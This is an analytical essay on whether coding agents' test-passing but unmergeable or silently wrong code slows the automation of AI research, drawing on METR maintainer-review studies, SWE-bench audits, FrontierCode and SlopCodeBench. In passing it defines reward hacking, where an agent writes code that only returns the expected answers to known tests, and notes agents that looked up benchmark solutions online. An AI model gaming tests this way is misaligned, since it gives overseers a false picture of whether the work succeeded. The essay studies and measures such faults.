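# Does poor code quality slow the automation of AI research engineering?

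## Research engineering, code quality and the two arguments

Research engineering is the work of writing, running and debugging the code for AI experiments, and of building the systems they run on. Coding agents, which are programs in which a language model reads files, writes code, runs it and reacts to the output, now do a growing part of this work. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of a researcher's job, so eight times the code does not mean eight times the research, as Kwa (2026) pointed out in an analysis of that figure for METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do.

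*When AI Builds AI*, the report of a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes some observers who expect fully automated AI research before long and others who see a mundane extension of existing software tools. One point in dispute is code quality. Agents often write code that passes its tests but that an experienced programmer would not accept into a shared project. Whether that slows the automation of AI research depends on what research code has to do well, which in turn depends on what research engineers do all day.

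### From idea to result

In 2024 Epoch AI, a research institute that follows trends in AI, interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers. Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, organized their accounts into a loop of hypotheses, experiments and results. In one example task that he presented to them, an engineer modifies the code of an existing language model, replacing its attention mechanism (the component that relates each word of a text to the others) with a "sparse" version that relates each word to only some of the others. The engineer then trains the altered model a little further and measures its performance.

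A researcher first decides that an idea is worth trying and plans which variants to compare on which data. The next step is prototype engineering, Owen's term for building the first working version of the experiment. One interviewee described this as starting from scratch and keeping everything as simple as possible. The code seldom works at once, so the researcher debugs it by reproducing the fault, finding its cause and changing the code. Performance engineering makes an existing implementation run faster or use less memory, usually inside a large and mature codebase. Someone also has to reserve the machines, start the jobs and monitor them for hardware problems or training runs that go wrong. Finally, the researcher checks whether the results support the hypothesis, and an unexpected number can lead to more debugging.

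All eight interviewees described engineering and debugging as important and slow. One had spent at least a month just on variants of sparse attention, and thought that an agent that could run well-defined experiments would take over 60% of their working time. Another expected the same agent to save hours or days on a project lasting several months. A third estimated that debugging takes about 70% of coding time, counting everything after the first failure as debugging. These are eight people's impressions, and nobody timed the work.

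The interviewees agreed that automation over the following five years would centre on coding and debugging, and would leave hypotheses and analysis to people. Two years later, that looks right about coding but perhaps too cautious about analysis. In *How LLMs could be used to make research better, rather than worse*, the machine-learning researcher Colin Raffel describes a small project in which a model also plotted the results and ran follow-up experiments. It took fifteen minutes and cost less than a dollar, and he or a student would have needed a day or two to do the same work. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) splits AI R&D into more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does the task end to end with little or no human involvement), though the ratings are the judgement of Epoch's staff.

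Two remarks from the 2024 interviews bear directly on code quality. Owen had placed debugging among the easier tasks to automate, partly because fixes are easy to verify. Three interviewees objected that bugs with an error message may be easier than bugs without one. One described the harder kind as "There's no explicit CUDA bug, but I'm getting the wrong results" (CUDA is Nvidia's system for programming graphics processors), and said help with those would be far more useful. Another interviewee imagined an agent that tries a method from a paper and reports failure, leaving it unclear whether the method doesn't work or the agent made a mistake.

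Prototype engineering also usually produces short-lived code, written for one experiment or a few and then abandoned, while performance engineering mostly goes into shared infrastructure, the training, data and evaluation code that many experiments reuse. But prototypes can become infrastructure. OpenAI's *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI*, a field report on research software across the sciences, notes that a lot of this software began as a prototype for a particular paper and became the long-lived infrastructure of a whole field.

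### Passing, maintainable, correct

"Good code" can mean several things, and a very small program is enough to show how they differ. Suppose a researcher wants to know what share of a set of questions a model answers correctly. The program gives the model the questions in batches, because the machine cannot hold them all in memory at once, and outputs one figure at the end.

Code passes its tests when it returns the expected output for each test's input. Here, the input might be two batches of four questions, with three right answers in one batch and one in the other, and the expected output would be 50%.

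Maintainability is how easily someone can later read, change and extend the code. For example, changing the batch size from 4 to 8 takes one edit if the code sets it in a single, clearly named place, but if the number 4 is typed into eleven different lines, the programmer has to find them all. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) treats maintainability as a core aspect of software engineering and also considers cases where the later programmer is an agent.

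For research purposes, code is correct when it computes what the researcher meant. Suppose the program calculates the accuracy of each batch and then averages those figures. On the test above, it correctly gives 50%. The researcher then runs it on ten questions, split into a batch of eight and a batch of two. The model answers six of the eight correctly and neither of the two. The program averages 75% and 0% and reports 37.5%, but the true accuracy is six out of ten, or 60%. The program doesn't crash or show a warning. A fault like this, in code that runs and passes its tests but gives a wrong result, is called a silent error.

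Code can pass its tests, be maintainable or be correct without having the other two properties. If the faulty averaging is buried in a tangle of copied lines, the program still passes its test but is neither maintainable nor correct. If the same averaging is written as a tidy, well-documented function and tested with unequal batches, it fails the test and is only maintainable. A notebook snippet that counts the right answers, divides by a hard-coded ten and prints 60% is correct, but nobody could reuse it, and it fails any test that calls a function by a name the snippet does not contain. Some real tests are this strict. In a 2026 analysis of coding benchmarks, OpenAI warned that tests from open-source projects often validate one specific change, and so can reject other sound solutions.

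Software projects have a further standard that combines these properties. A change is mergeable when the project's maintainers, who decide what enters it, would accept it without substantial further work. They may reject a change because it is untidy or because it does the wrong thing. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the test-passing changes by agents from 2024 and 2025, a figure that includes both kinds of rejection. In research, the two kinds of fault may do very different amounts of harm.

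### What a test-graded score measures

Most published measurements of coding agents come from an automated grader, a program that scores an agent's code, usually by running tests the agent has not seen. Hiding the tests makes reward hacking harder. An agent reward hacks when it passes a test or raises its score without doing the intended task, for example by writing a function that only returns the expected answers to known test questions.

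Whoever writes the tests has to know the right output, and software engineers call the source of that knowledge a test oracle. The oracle can be a hand calculation for the accuracy program, or the old tool's output for a faster version of that tool. An experiment as a whole often has no oracle, because researchers run it to learn something nobody knows yet. Tests can then cover the parts with known answers, and somebody has to judge the rest. In OpenAI's account of its scientific-computing case studies, agents often produced a first implementation quickly, but edge cases and subtle numerical differences took much longer to resolve, and people judged whether the results were scientifically valid.

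METR uses graded tasks to estimate its best-known measure, the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model can complete at a given success rate. To measure length, METR estimates how long skilled people need for each of a set of mostly software and research tasks. It then has models attempt the same tasks and fits a curve relating task length to the chance of success. The 50% time horizon is the length at which that chance is 50%. METR estimated it at about 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. This is the time people would need, not the time the model can work unattended, and models usually finish such tasks much faster than people do.

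Forecasters want to know the research speedup, which is how many times faster valid research results arrive with AI than without it. A group that goes from ten valid results a year to twenty has a speedup of two. A group that goes from ten valid results a year to thirty results, ten of them wrong, has the same speedup but also has to deal with the wrong results. Kwa distinguishes researcher uplift, the change in a researcher's own output, from the speedup of research and development as a whole, which also depends on computing power. A researcher who writes experiments twice as fast but waits in the same queue for machines will not get results twice as fast.

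Forecasters often get from one measure to the other by extrapolating a trend. According to Epoch AI, the *AI 2027* scenario extrapolated METR's time horizon to date the arrival of "superhuman coders" and, from that, the automation of AI research. METR (2025) wrote that if trends hold, agents may match human researchers at months-long projects in under a decade, and that under some economic models, many years of progress would then take months. It also acknowledged significant disagreement about what the measurements imply.

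METR itself has given reasons to be careful with the extrapolation. In a January 2026 note on the limits of time horizons, METR observed that developers can train a model on anything a program can grade, so gradable tasks are likely to overstate performance on real work. Some tasks are worth handing over only at a success rate of 98% or more. Estimating a research speedup from a time horizon would require measuring how long people spend prompting agents, waiting for them, checking their output and writing code by hand. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) adds that research coders have to implement algorithms that a paper only half specifies, reproduce undocumented design choices and validate scientific claims, so a high score on standard software benchmarks does not directly imply readiness for research coding.

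Two agents can have the same score even if their code is flawed in different ways. Suppose each passes 80 of 100 tasks, but one writes untidy code with correct results, while the other writes clean code with a silent error in a quarter of its passing programs. If the tasks were the same lengths, the agents could also have the same time horizon. On 100 one-off experiments, the first agent would deliver 80 sound results and the second would deliver 60, with no indication of which ones were sound. On a training system that fifty people will alter over the next two years, the untidy code would cause problems too. A forecaster who discounts the score for "poor code quality" without distinguishing untidy code from silent errors could therefore discount it too much or too little.

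### The two arguments

The short-lived-code argument is that maintainability helps only when somebody comes back to the code, and most experiment code has no later reader. A commenter on the essay *Write good enough code quickly* thought careful abstractions were typically not worth the effort in self-contained projects with small teams and a fixed end, and gave machine-learning research as an example. Agents further reduce the effort of writing code, so a researcher can produce five versions and keep one or none; "exploration code becomes disposable", in the words of *Experimental engineering*. Some go further and claim that maintainability mattered only because humans read the code. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) set out to test this recurring claim, and METR's *Research Update* (2025) raised a similar possibility but described it as somewhat unlikely. The argument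 predicts that research speedups will keep pace with agents' test-graded scores, even if maintainers would reject much of the agents' code.

The silent-error argument concerns the results of research code, which can matter even when the code is short-lived. A script may be used for only a day, while its result goes into a paper or decides which method gets the next month of computing time. A crash wastes an hour or so, but a wrong figure that looks plausible wastes whatever work people build on it, unless someone takes the time to check. Even BlueDot Impact's *Why you should vibe-code your AI safety research sprint project*, which tells newcomers with thirty hours for a project to let agents write all the code, agrees that they must make sure the code runs the experiment they intended. The Transmitter, a neuroscience publication, has published the stricter advice that researchers should closely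 examine any code that generates a scientific result. If the argument is right, research speedups will fall short of what test-graded scores suggest, even where nobody will ever open the code again.

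## What reviewers find wrong with code that passes its tests

Open-source projects keep a public record of each reported problem (an "issue"), the change that fixed it and the tests that came with the change. This makes it convenient to compare code that passes tests with code that maintainers would merge. Researchers can have an agent attempt an old issue, run the project's tests on its code, and then have a person review the code as a maintainer would. METR has done this twice, first with its own staff as reviewers and then with maintainers.

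### Fifteen submissions, none mergeable

In its August 2025 study, METR investigated why experienced developers in its trial had worked more slowly with AI tools, even though Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour and the trial's tasks often took about that long. METR took 18 issues from two of the projects in the trial. Fifteen came from stdlib-js, a JavaScript library with eight million lines of code, and three from hypothesis, a Python testing tool with about 100,000. The issues had taken maintainers 20 minutes to four hours each, and 1.3 hours on average. Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked in a ready-made development environment and could not see the tests.

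Its code passed the tests 38% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 19 points either way. METR staff then read one submission for each of 15 issues and judged whether it was mergeable. None of the 15 was, including the four that had passed the tests. The table gives the share of submissions with each kind of fault. (Linting means automatic checks for style and common mistakes.)

| Fault | Failed the tests (11 submissions) | Passed the tests (4 submissions) |
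|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Major parts lack adequate tests | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Linting, formatting or typing problems | 73% | 75% |
| Other quality problems, such as verbose or brittle code | 64% | 50% |

The right-hand column covers only four submissions, so 25% is one submission. If half of all test-passing submissions were mergeable, all four would still be unmergeable one time in sixteen. The study is good evidence that code can pass its tests and still need work, but very weak evidence of how often this happens. Every submission had at least three of the five kinds of fault, and all kinds except core function faults were about as common in passing code as in failing code.

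METR also estimated how long a person would need to make each submission mergeable. The average was 42 minutes for all 15 submissions and 26 minutes for the four that had passed their tests, with a minimum of 15 minutes. Twenty-six minutes is about a third of the time the maintainers had needed to do the whole task themselves. METR's staff made these rough estimates by comparing the agent's code with the human solution.

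Much of the repair would go into things that a one-off experiment doesn't need. One issue asked for a function that cuts a piece out of a text while counting each visible character as one unit, even an emoji that the computer stores as several codes. The agent's function did this correctly, but it was longer than the human version, ignored the library's existing counting function and added needless input checks. METR estimated that the repair would take 15 minutes.

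Another issue was less clear-cut. The task was to write a function that applies an operation to every element of a list. Unlike the human version, the agent's version skipped any gaps in the list. No test used a list with gaps, and METR's reviewer was unsure which behaviour was right. In a script that counts data points, the same difference could change the count without any warning.

### Review by the projects' own maintainers

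METR (2026) followed this with a larger study using SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 issues from 12 Python projects. Four maintainers reviewed 296 agent submissions across 95 issues. Two of the maintainers were from scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one from Sphinx (a documentation generator) and one from pytest (a testing tool). The submissions came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tasks were much smaller than in the first study, with human fixes that changed about 17 lines on average, compared with more than 500.

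The maintainers reviewed the code on GitHub, as they normally would, and METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written it. METR did ask them to ignore missing tests, which favored the agents because missing tests had been the most common fault in the first study's passing code.

Maintainers can also disagree with each other, or with their own past decisions. To measure this, METR had them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years earlier, and the maintainers accepted 68%. METR therefore treated 68% as a full score and divided the agents' acceptance rates by it.

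METR published an average gap between test scores and acceptance of 34.9 percentage points before the adjustment and 24.2 points (standard error 2.7) after it. These figures imply that about 57.6% of the agents' attempts passed the tests and that maintainers would have accepted about 22.7%, counting every attempt that failed the tests as a rejection. The adjustment divides 22.7% by 0.68, the share of human changes that maintainers accepted, which gives 33.4%. The test score stays at 57.6% because all the human changes pass the tests, so the gap falls to 24.2 points.

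METR's "roughly half" comes from the same figures. Among submissions that passed the tests, the implied rejection rate is 61% before the adjustment and 42% after it.

Dividing by 68% is reasonable if maintainers reject good agent code as often as good human code and never accept bad code. If they accept some bad code, the adjusted figure overstates the agents' performance. The 68% also comes from only 47 human changes, so the true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 81%. That would put the gap between roughly 16 and 30 points, and METR's standard error does not include this uncertainty. Still, a gap remains across that whole range, and METR found one in each of the three projects separately.

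The gap also doesn't seem to come only from maintainers being fussy about final details. METR got very similar results in a second analysis, which counted a submission as a success if the maintainer judged it to be at least 80% of the way to mergeable. About 85% of the human changes met that standard.

METR also calculated a time horizon under each standard. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the 50% horizon was about 50 minutes when the automated grader judged success and about 8 minutes when the maintainers did. This difference looks much larger than 24 points because success falls only slowly as tasks get longer, so a modest drop in the success rate at every length moves the 50% point a long way. Most of the benchmark's tasks fall in a narrow range of lengths, which makes both horizons unstable, and METR regards only the existence of a large difference as robust.

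It is much less clear whether the gap is growing. Adjusted acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores (standard error 5.5), a difference that is significant at the 10% level but not at the usual 5%. The difference shrinks to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1) when METR includes only models that were the best available at their release. In scikit-learn the trend was the opposite. Using the same data, the blog Entropic Thoughts found that a constant acceptance rate fits the later models better than a rising one, and concluded that language models had not become better programmers for over a year. A handful of models is weak evidence for that conclusion. Models can also improve while their acceptance rate stays flat, since code that used to fail its tests may now fail only on style.

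Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, while a human contributor usually revises a change after review, so METR did not claim that agents can't write mergeable code. METR thought better prompting could fix many of the quality problems, and it said models newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5 might do better.

### Untidy code, broken neighbours and wrong behaviour

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. "Code quality" covered verbose code and code that ignored the project's standards, which are mostly maintainability problems. The other two reasons concerned correctness, even though all these submissions had passed the tests. "Breaks other code" meant that a submission had damaged another part of the project, and "core functionality" meant that it contained bugs or had not properly solved the issue.

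The mix of failures varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more core faults in its passing code. With Claude Opus 4, many attempts that would have failed the tests with earlier models fell short only on quality, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than the Claude models.

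Other work suggests how much of the gap is wrong behaviour. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) strengthened the tests for SWE-bench Verified by finding lines that the old tests never ran and plausible but wrong fixes that they let through. The new tests rejected 2,184 (19.78%) of 11,041 submissions that had passed the original tests. The submissions came from the 30 leading agents, and the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. Earlier estimates were lower. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites one study in which 7.8% of passing submissions from three systems were wrong, and another that found 12.75% among 251 submissions from an agent built on GPT-4. The *SWE-ABS* figure may be higher because the search was more thorough, but language models wrote the new tests and helped decide which fixes counted as wrong, so the tests may have rejected some correct code.

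Comparing these rates with METR's gives a rough estimate of how many rejections were due to wrong behaviour. Out of 100 test-passing submissions, METR's maintainers rejected 61, or 42 after the adjustment. If 20 of the 100 behaved wrongly, that would account for between a third and a half of the rejections; if only 8 did, between an eighth and a fifth. The estimate could be fairly inaccurate, because the studies used different agents and a maintainer reading the code may overlook faults that a new test exposes. Still, it suggests that wrong behaviour and other faults each account for a non-negligible share of rejections.

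Wrong behaviour also includes errors that are not silent. In one example from Yu and colleagues, the task was to change how Django, a web framework, passes a database password to another program. Twenty-five submissions left out the required conversion of the password to text and still passed, because the original test used only text passwords. With a numeric password, their code would stop with an error message, so someone would notice the fault.

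Some review comments fall between style and correctness. *SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected requirements from real code reviews, discarded those about formatting, naming or documentation, and kept those that a program could check, such as not breaking existing users' code. It built 303 repair tasks around them, each with one set of tests for the repair and another for the reviewer's requirement. Across four models, 221 of the 644 repairs that passed the first set failed the second, even though the agents had been told the requirement.

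These tasks illustrate what reviewers require, but they do not show how often such violations occur in ordinary work, because the researchers chose cases in which a natural repair could pass the first tests and still violate the requirement. In one task, a program that exports a table has to stop with an error if the table contains an unsupported type of data, and the reviewer requires the error message to name the type. A researcher who gets a vaguer message loses a few minutes. Under other requirements, a repair must cover a whole class of inputs and not only the case in the report. GPT-5.5 met 63% of these when its repair passed the first tests. A repair that is too narrow leaves the program handling the remaining inputs incorrectly, which could easily become a silent error.

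He and colleagues also tested, in effect, METR's suggestion about prompting. GPT-5.5 violated the requirement in about 45% of its otherwise successful repairs when the instructions left it out, and in 29.5% when they included it. Clearer instructions helped a good deal but left most of the violations in place. They also depend on somebody knowing the requirement beforehand.

The short-lived-code argument justifies ignoring rejections for untidiness when nobody will reuse the code, but not rejections of code that did the wrong thing. The silent-error argument applies to only some of that wrong code, since the rest would crash or give an obviously strange result. A forecaster who uses the whole 24-point gap to measure either untidiness or silent errors will therefore overcount.

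### Correct code that fails its tests

Tests can also be too harsh. OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro, a later benchmark with longer and more realistic tasks, after deciding that SWE-bench Verified no longer gave a meaningful signal. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 of them as suspect. Investigator agents supervised by a researcher then examined the flagged tasks, which led to a count of 200 broken tasks. In a separate review, five experienced software engineers examined each flagged task and counted 249 as broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

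Some of the broken tasks had over-strict tests, which required details missing from the instructions. Others had instructions that left out a requirement or suggested the wrong behaviour. All of these faults can make correct code fail. A further group had tests that covered too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete solution could pass. The engineers chose this as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks, while the agent-assisted review put it at 4.1%. On either count, most of the broken tasks had faults that make scores too low.

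The published scores were not necessarily too low overall. The best pass rate on the benchmark had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only 70% of the tasks were sound, the model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. It might have guessed the unstated requirements, remembered the public solution or benefited from the weak tests, and the score alone does not show which.

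Tests that reject valid code seem to have had little effect on METR's comparison. METR had maintainers read 31 submissions that had failed the SWE-bench Verified tests, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where this had happened. Correcting for it barely changed the results, though the 31 submissions were not a random sample.

### Evidence from newer models

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a repeat of the March study with 2026 models. It comes from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, and describes a benchmark of 150 tasks written by maintainers of 36 open-source projects, who spent more than 40 hours on each task. The maintainers listed what they would require before merging a change. A submission that fails any criterion marked as a "blocker" scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of the criteria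 that it meets.

Claude Opus 4.8, the best model at the benchmark's release in June 2026, scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% on the hardest 50. Claude Opus 4.8's scores imply about 87% on the easiest 50 tasks, assuming the same settings worked best on all three sets of tasks. How close a 2026 model seems to producing mergeable code therefore depends heavily on the choice of tasks.

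One task required a new function for printing all of a program's warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The user would see the same text either way. The maintainer had made this a blocker because a later change to the function would affect only the first line, though the fault would be harmless in code that nobody will change again.

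FrontierCode cannot show whether METR's gap has narrowed, because its scores combine behaviour with quality and its tasks are deliberately hard. Some of the criteria rely on a language model's judgement, and Cognition has a commercial interest in the subject, although the results it published rank other companies' models. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, Cognition later revised the benchmark to give zero to agents that looked up solutions on the internet, and has since moved its leaderboard to version 2.0, so scores from different versions are hard to compare. The first version does show that a strong model of mid-2026 still often failed to meet maintainers' requirements on difficult tasks, even with the project's guidelines in its instructions.

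### From open-source projects to experiments

The projects in METR's studies are mature tools with many users. METR pointed out that a project with hundreds of contributors needs very high standards for documentation, formatting and tests, and that much other software does not. Prototype engineering is an obvious example of work that doesn't need them, and most of the faults in the August table would not matter to a researcher doing it. Shared infrastructure is closer to the projects METR studied, and scikit-learn is itself shared infrastructure for much research.

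A self-contained script has no surrounding code for an agent to damage. But when an agent adds a new attention mechanism to a laboratory's training code, it may alter other people's experiments, and those people may not know about the change.

Wrong core behaviour matters in any research code, but the rates from these studies may not apply to new experiments. The maintainers reviewed small changes to projects they knew well, and they had a written description of the problem. A new experiment usually involves more code, less complete instructions and no known correct output to test against, so agents may make more mistakes and reviewers may catch fewer of them.

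Even a maintainer's approval is limited evidence that code works as intended. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) looked at fixes that AI agents and humans wrote to make software run faster, which is close to the performance engineering that AI laboratories do. Maintainers merged 41% of the agents' fixes and 80% of the human ones. When the researchers measured 30 of the merged agent fixes, nine gave no significant speed gain or made the program slower on its main workload. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests that came with the fixes also passed on the original code, so passing them did not show that the fix worked.

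## What low maintainability costs over the life of research code

Most of the faults that METR's staff found in test-passing code would take a person about half an hour to fix. Whether that is worth the time depends on how often people will return to the code.

### When tidying pays for itself

Suppose that cleaning up a program takes *q* minutes, and that every later edit takes *d* minutes longer if nobody cleans it up. If the researcher expects *n* later edits, cleaning up saves *n* × *d* minutes, so it pays only when

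*n* × *d* > *q*

METR's *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation*, the August 2025 study of 15 submissions, gives a rough value of 26 minutes for *q*, based on the average repair time for code that had passed its tests. METR did not measure *d*. If it were five minutes, for example, five later edits would save 25 minutes and six would save 30, so cleaning up would save time overall only from the sixth edit. A researcher who runs a script, adjusts it twice and moves on would be better off not cleaning it up.

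Both figures could easily be wrong for experiment code. METR's 26 minutes includes the tests and documentation that a large library needs, while a researcher might be content with clearer names and all the settings in one place. An agent could also do the cleanup, so that the researcher only has to check it. The table shows the first edit by which cleaning up has saved more time than it took, under different assumptions.

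| Extra time per later edit | Clean-up takes 26 minutes | Clean-up takes 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 27th edit | 6th edit |
| 5 minutes | 6th edit | 2nd edit |
| 15 minutes | 2nd edit | 1st edit |

The low cost of agents therefore supports both sides of the argument, because agents make it easier to write untidy code and throw it away, and also easier to tidy it up.

Researchers can also wait to see which code survives before deciding whether to clean it up. Suppose they write 100 scripts, never touch 90 of them again, and edit the other ten 20 times each. Cleaning up all 100 at the start, at 26 minutes each, would take 2,600 minutes and save only 1,000, or five minutes per edit. If they instead clean up a script only after its third edit, they lose 15 minutes to the mess and spend 26 on cleanup for each of the ten. That comes to 410 minutes, compared with 1,000 if they never clean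 up anything. The short-lived-code argument can therefore still hold when some scripts survive, as long as people notice them early. One researcher has a similar rule of thumb, which is to start everything in a messy notebook and reorganize when the code becomes unpleasant to work with.

Tidying too early can also save less than *d* per edit. *Research Code*, an essay that a researcher published in March 2024, admits that such code is often messy and hard to maintain. But it points out that researchers don't know in advance how they will reach their goal, and that the goal has usually moved by the time they get there. They keep notes on what failed instead of writing design documents, and they try out one-off implementations instead of writing a test for each part. A careful structure is useful only if the later changes are the ones its designer had in mind, and in research they often aren't.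 In an online discussion of similar habits, a physics doctoral student didn't care whether a script was legible because nobody, including its author, would use it again.

Agents might also make *d* smaller. As possible reasons, METR pointed to an AI system's greater memorized knowledge, better short-term memory and faster typing. METR still doubted this, because documentation, formatting and tests seem generally useful as a project grows. This reason hardly applies to a fifty-line script.

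The full argument about AI research combines METR's figures with these defences of messy code, though nobody quoted here makes all of it. It is a good argument if *n* is usually small.

### How scripts outlive their purpose

*Research Code* itself gives a reason to doubt that. When something works, its author leaves the code in place as a "beacon", and finds it easiest to "treat the beacon code as immutable and branch off of it". Failed attempts are short-lived, but successful ones become the starting point for later work. Each new branch counts toward *n* even though nobody edits the beacon, because somebody has to read the beacon and work out what to change in the copy. A low average *n* across all scripts can therefore hide high values for the few that a research project depends on.

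The physics student was in a similar position. The student's throwaway scripts ran on top of another researcher's program, and the student was very glad that the researcher had tidied it up before publishing it.

Programmers call the extra work that a quick solution causes later technical debt. In the terms used above, *q* is the principal and *d* is the interest on each edit. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), the classic account for machine learning by Sculley and colleagues at Google, points out that the learning algorithm is only a small part of the code in a real system. Most of the rest collects and checks data, configures the system, manages machines and monitors the system as it runs.

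Sculley and colleagues described leftover experimental code as one of the problems. The quickest way to try a variant is often to add a branch to the existing program that runs only when someone switches on a setting. One branch does little harm, but if nobody removes branches when experiments end, they pile up, and the next programmer has to make sure that their change works with them. Ten on/off settings allow 1,024 combinations, and no team will test them all. The paper was about production systems written by people, but a laboratory's training code can grow in the same way, and agents can add branches much faster.

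Researchers also have little incentive to clean up shared code. If 30 researchers each edit the same data-loading program once and lose five minutes because it is untidy, they lose 150 minutes in total. Spending 26 minutes to clean it up would benefit the group, but no researcher would gain by doing it alone, because each would save only five minutes. Waiting to clean up a script until it proves useful works well when one person owns it, but shared code needs someone whose job is to notice when cleanup is worthwhile.

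None of these accounts gives a figure for how much research code survives. A laboratory could roughly estimate this from its version history by counting the experiment files that anyone edited or copied more than a month after their first run.

### What happens when agents extend their own code

If agents write most of a laboratory's code, the next editor will usually be an agent too, often with no memory of how the code was written. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) recreates this situation. It has 36 programming problems, each divided into three to eight steps called checkpoints, for a total of 196 checkpoints. At the first checkpoint, the agent writes a program from scratch. At each later one, it receives a new requirement and its own earlier program, but not the earlier conversation. It never sees the tests. The requirements specify only the program's external behavior,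 so the agent chooses the internal structure and then has to build on it.

One of the problems asks for a tool that searches source code. At the first checkpoint, the tool only has to find text in Python files. At the second, it also has to handle JavaScript and C++, and later checkpoints add searches based on the structure of the code, automatic fixes and three more languages. An agent that scattered Python-specific logic through the first version will have a lot to change at the second checkpoint and again at the fifth. A few of the problems are like small pieces of research infrastructure, such as a program that merges configuration files for training runs and one that generates synthetic data by sending requests to a language model.

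Orlanski and colleagues measured untidiness in two ways. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicates or match known patterns of wasteful code. Erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in complicated functions, those with a cyclomatic complexity above 10. Cyclomatic complexity is the number of independent paths through a function, and it goes up by one with every decision such as an "if". Each function's contribution to the program's total is its cyclomatic complexity multiplied by the square root of its length in lines.

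For example, suppose a program has one 100-line function with a complexity of 12 and ten 16-line functions, each with a complexity of 3. The long function contributes 12 × 10 = 120. The short ones contribute 3 × 4 = 12 each, or 120 in total, so the program's erosion is 50%.

Across 15 models, erosion rose in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of complicated functions in a program rose from 3.6 to 23.7. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 kept adding to its program's main function, which grew from 38 lines to 240 while its complexity rose from 13 to 92. By the end, the function handled seven command-line options with seven nearly identical pairs of branches, where a single helper function would have been enough.

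The researchers also applied the measures to 473 open-source Python projects. Average erosion was 0.34 in those projects and 0.68 in the agents' programs. Erosion also rose over time in 53% of the open-source projects, so people have the same tendency to some extent. It rose about five times faster per step in the agents' programs, but the steps are hard to compare. An agent's step was one checkpoint, which adds a whole feature. For each open-source project, the researchers randomly picked up to 30 saved changes from its history, so the amount of work between measurements could be very small or very large.

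All this is evidence that agents' code gets untidier as they extend it, but not yet that the untidiness adds time to the next edit, which is the quantity *d* in the break-even formula. The average price of a checkpoint did rise 2.2-fold from the first to the last, and the share of checkpoints at which the agents passed the core tests fell from 64.6% to 35.5%. But the programs were also longer by then, and the later requirements may have been harder.

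Orlanski and colleagues checked how well erosion at one checkpoint predicts results at the next. Erosion had almost no correlation with the next checkpoint's pass rate (−0.018) and only a weak one with its cost (0.167). The number of lines in the program was a much better predictor of both, with correlations of −0.212 and 0.502. Length accounts for about 25% of the variation in cost, and erosion for about 3%. Long programs are expensive to extend, but these figures give little sign that badly organized programs are much worse than well-organized ones of the same length. Verbose code is also longer, so some of the effect of length may be an effect of untidiness.

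In a more direct experiment, they prompted three models to avoid bad habits such as needless checks and over-engineering. The code started out much tidier than without these instructions, but it usually got worse at about the same rate. If tidy code were a lot easier for agents to extend, the runs with tidier code should have been cheaper or more successful.

| Model and instructions | Average erosion | Cost per checkpoint | Checkpoints with every test passed |
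|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex, basic | 0.64 | $0.66 | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, avoid bad habits | 0.42 | $0.73 | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4, basic | 0.51 | $0.72 | 10.7% |
| GPT-5.4, avoid bad habits | 0.28 | $0.90 | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.5, basic | 0.49 | $1.51 | 14.8% |
| GPT-5.5, avoid bad habits | 0.21 | $1.68 | 9.2% |

All three models cost more with the extra instructions, and none passed every test more often. GPT-5.5's drop was 11 checkpoints out of 196, which may be partly due to chance, and the instructions may have distracted the models from the task. The problems also end after at most eight checkpoints, so a benefit that takes 20 edits to appear would not have shown up, and shared infrastructure goes through far more than 20. Over a handful of edits, though, the results fit the short-lived-code argument well, since the agents in effect spent *q* and got no benefit from it.

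A typical checkpoint took GPT-5.5 six minutes and cost a dollar or two, and doubling that would hardly matter to a laboratory. Failure costs more because a person may have to step in and find out what went wrong. No agent passed all the tests for even one problem, and we can't determine from the benchmark how many of those failures better-structured code would have prevented.

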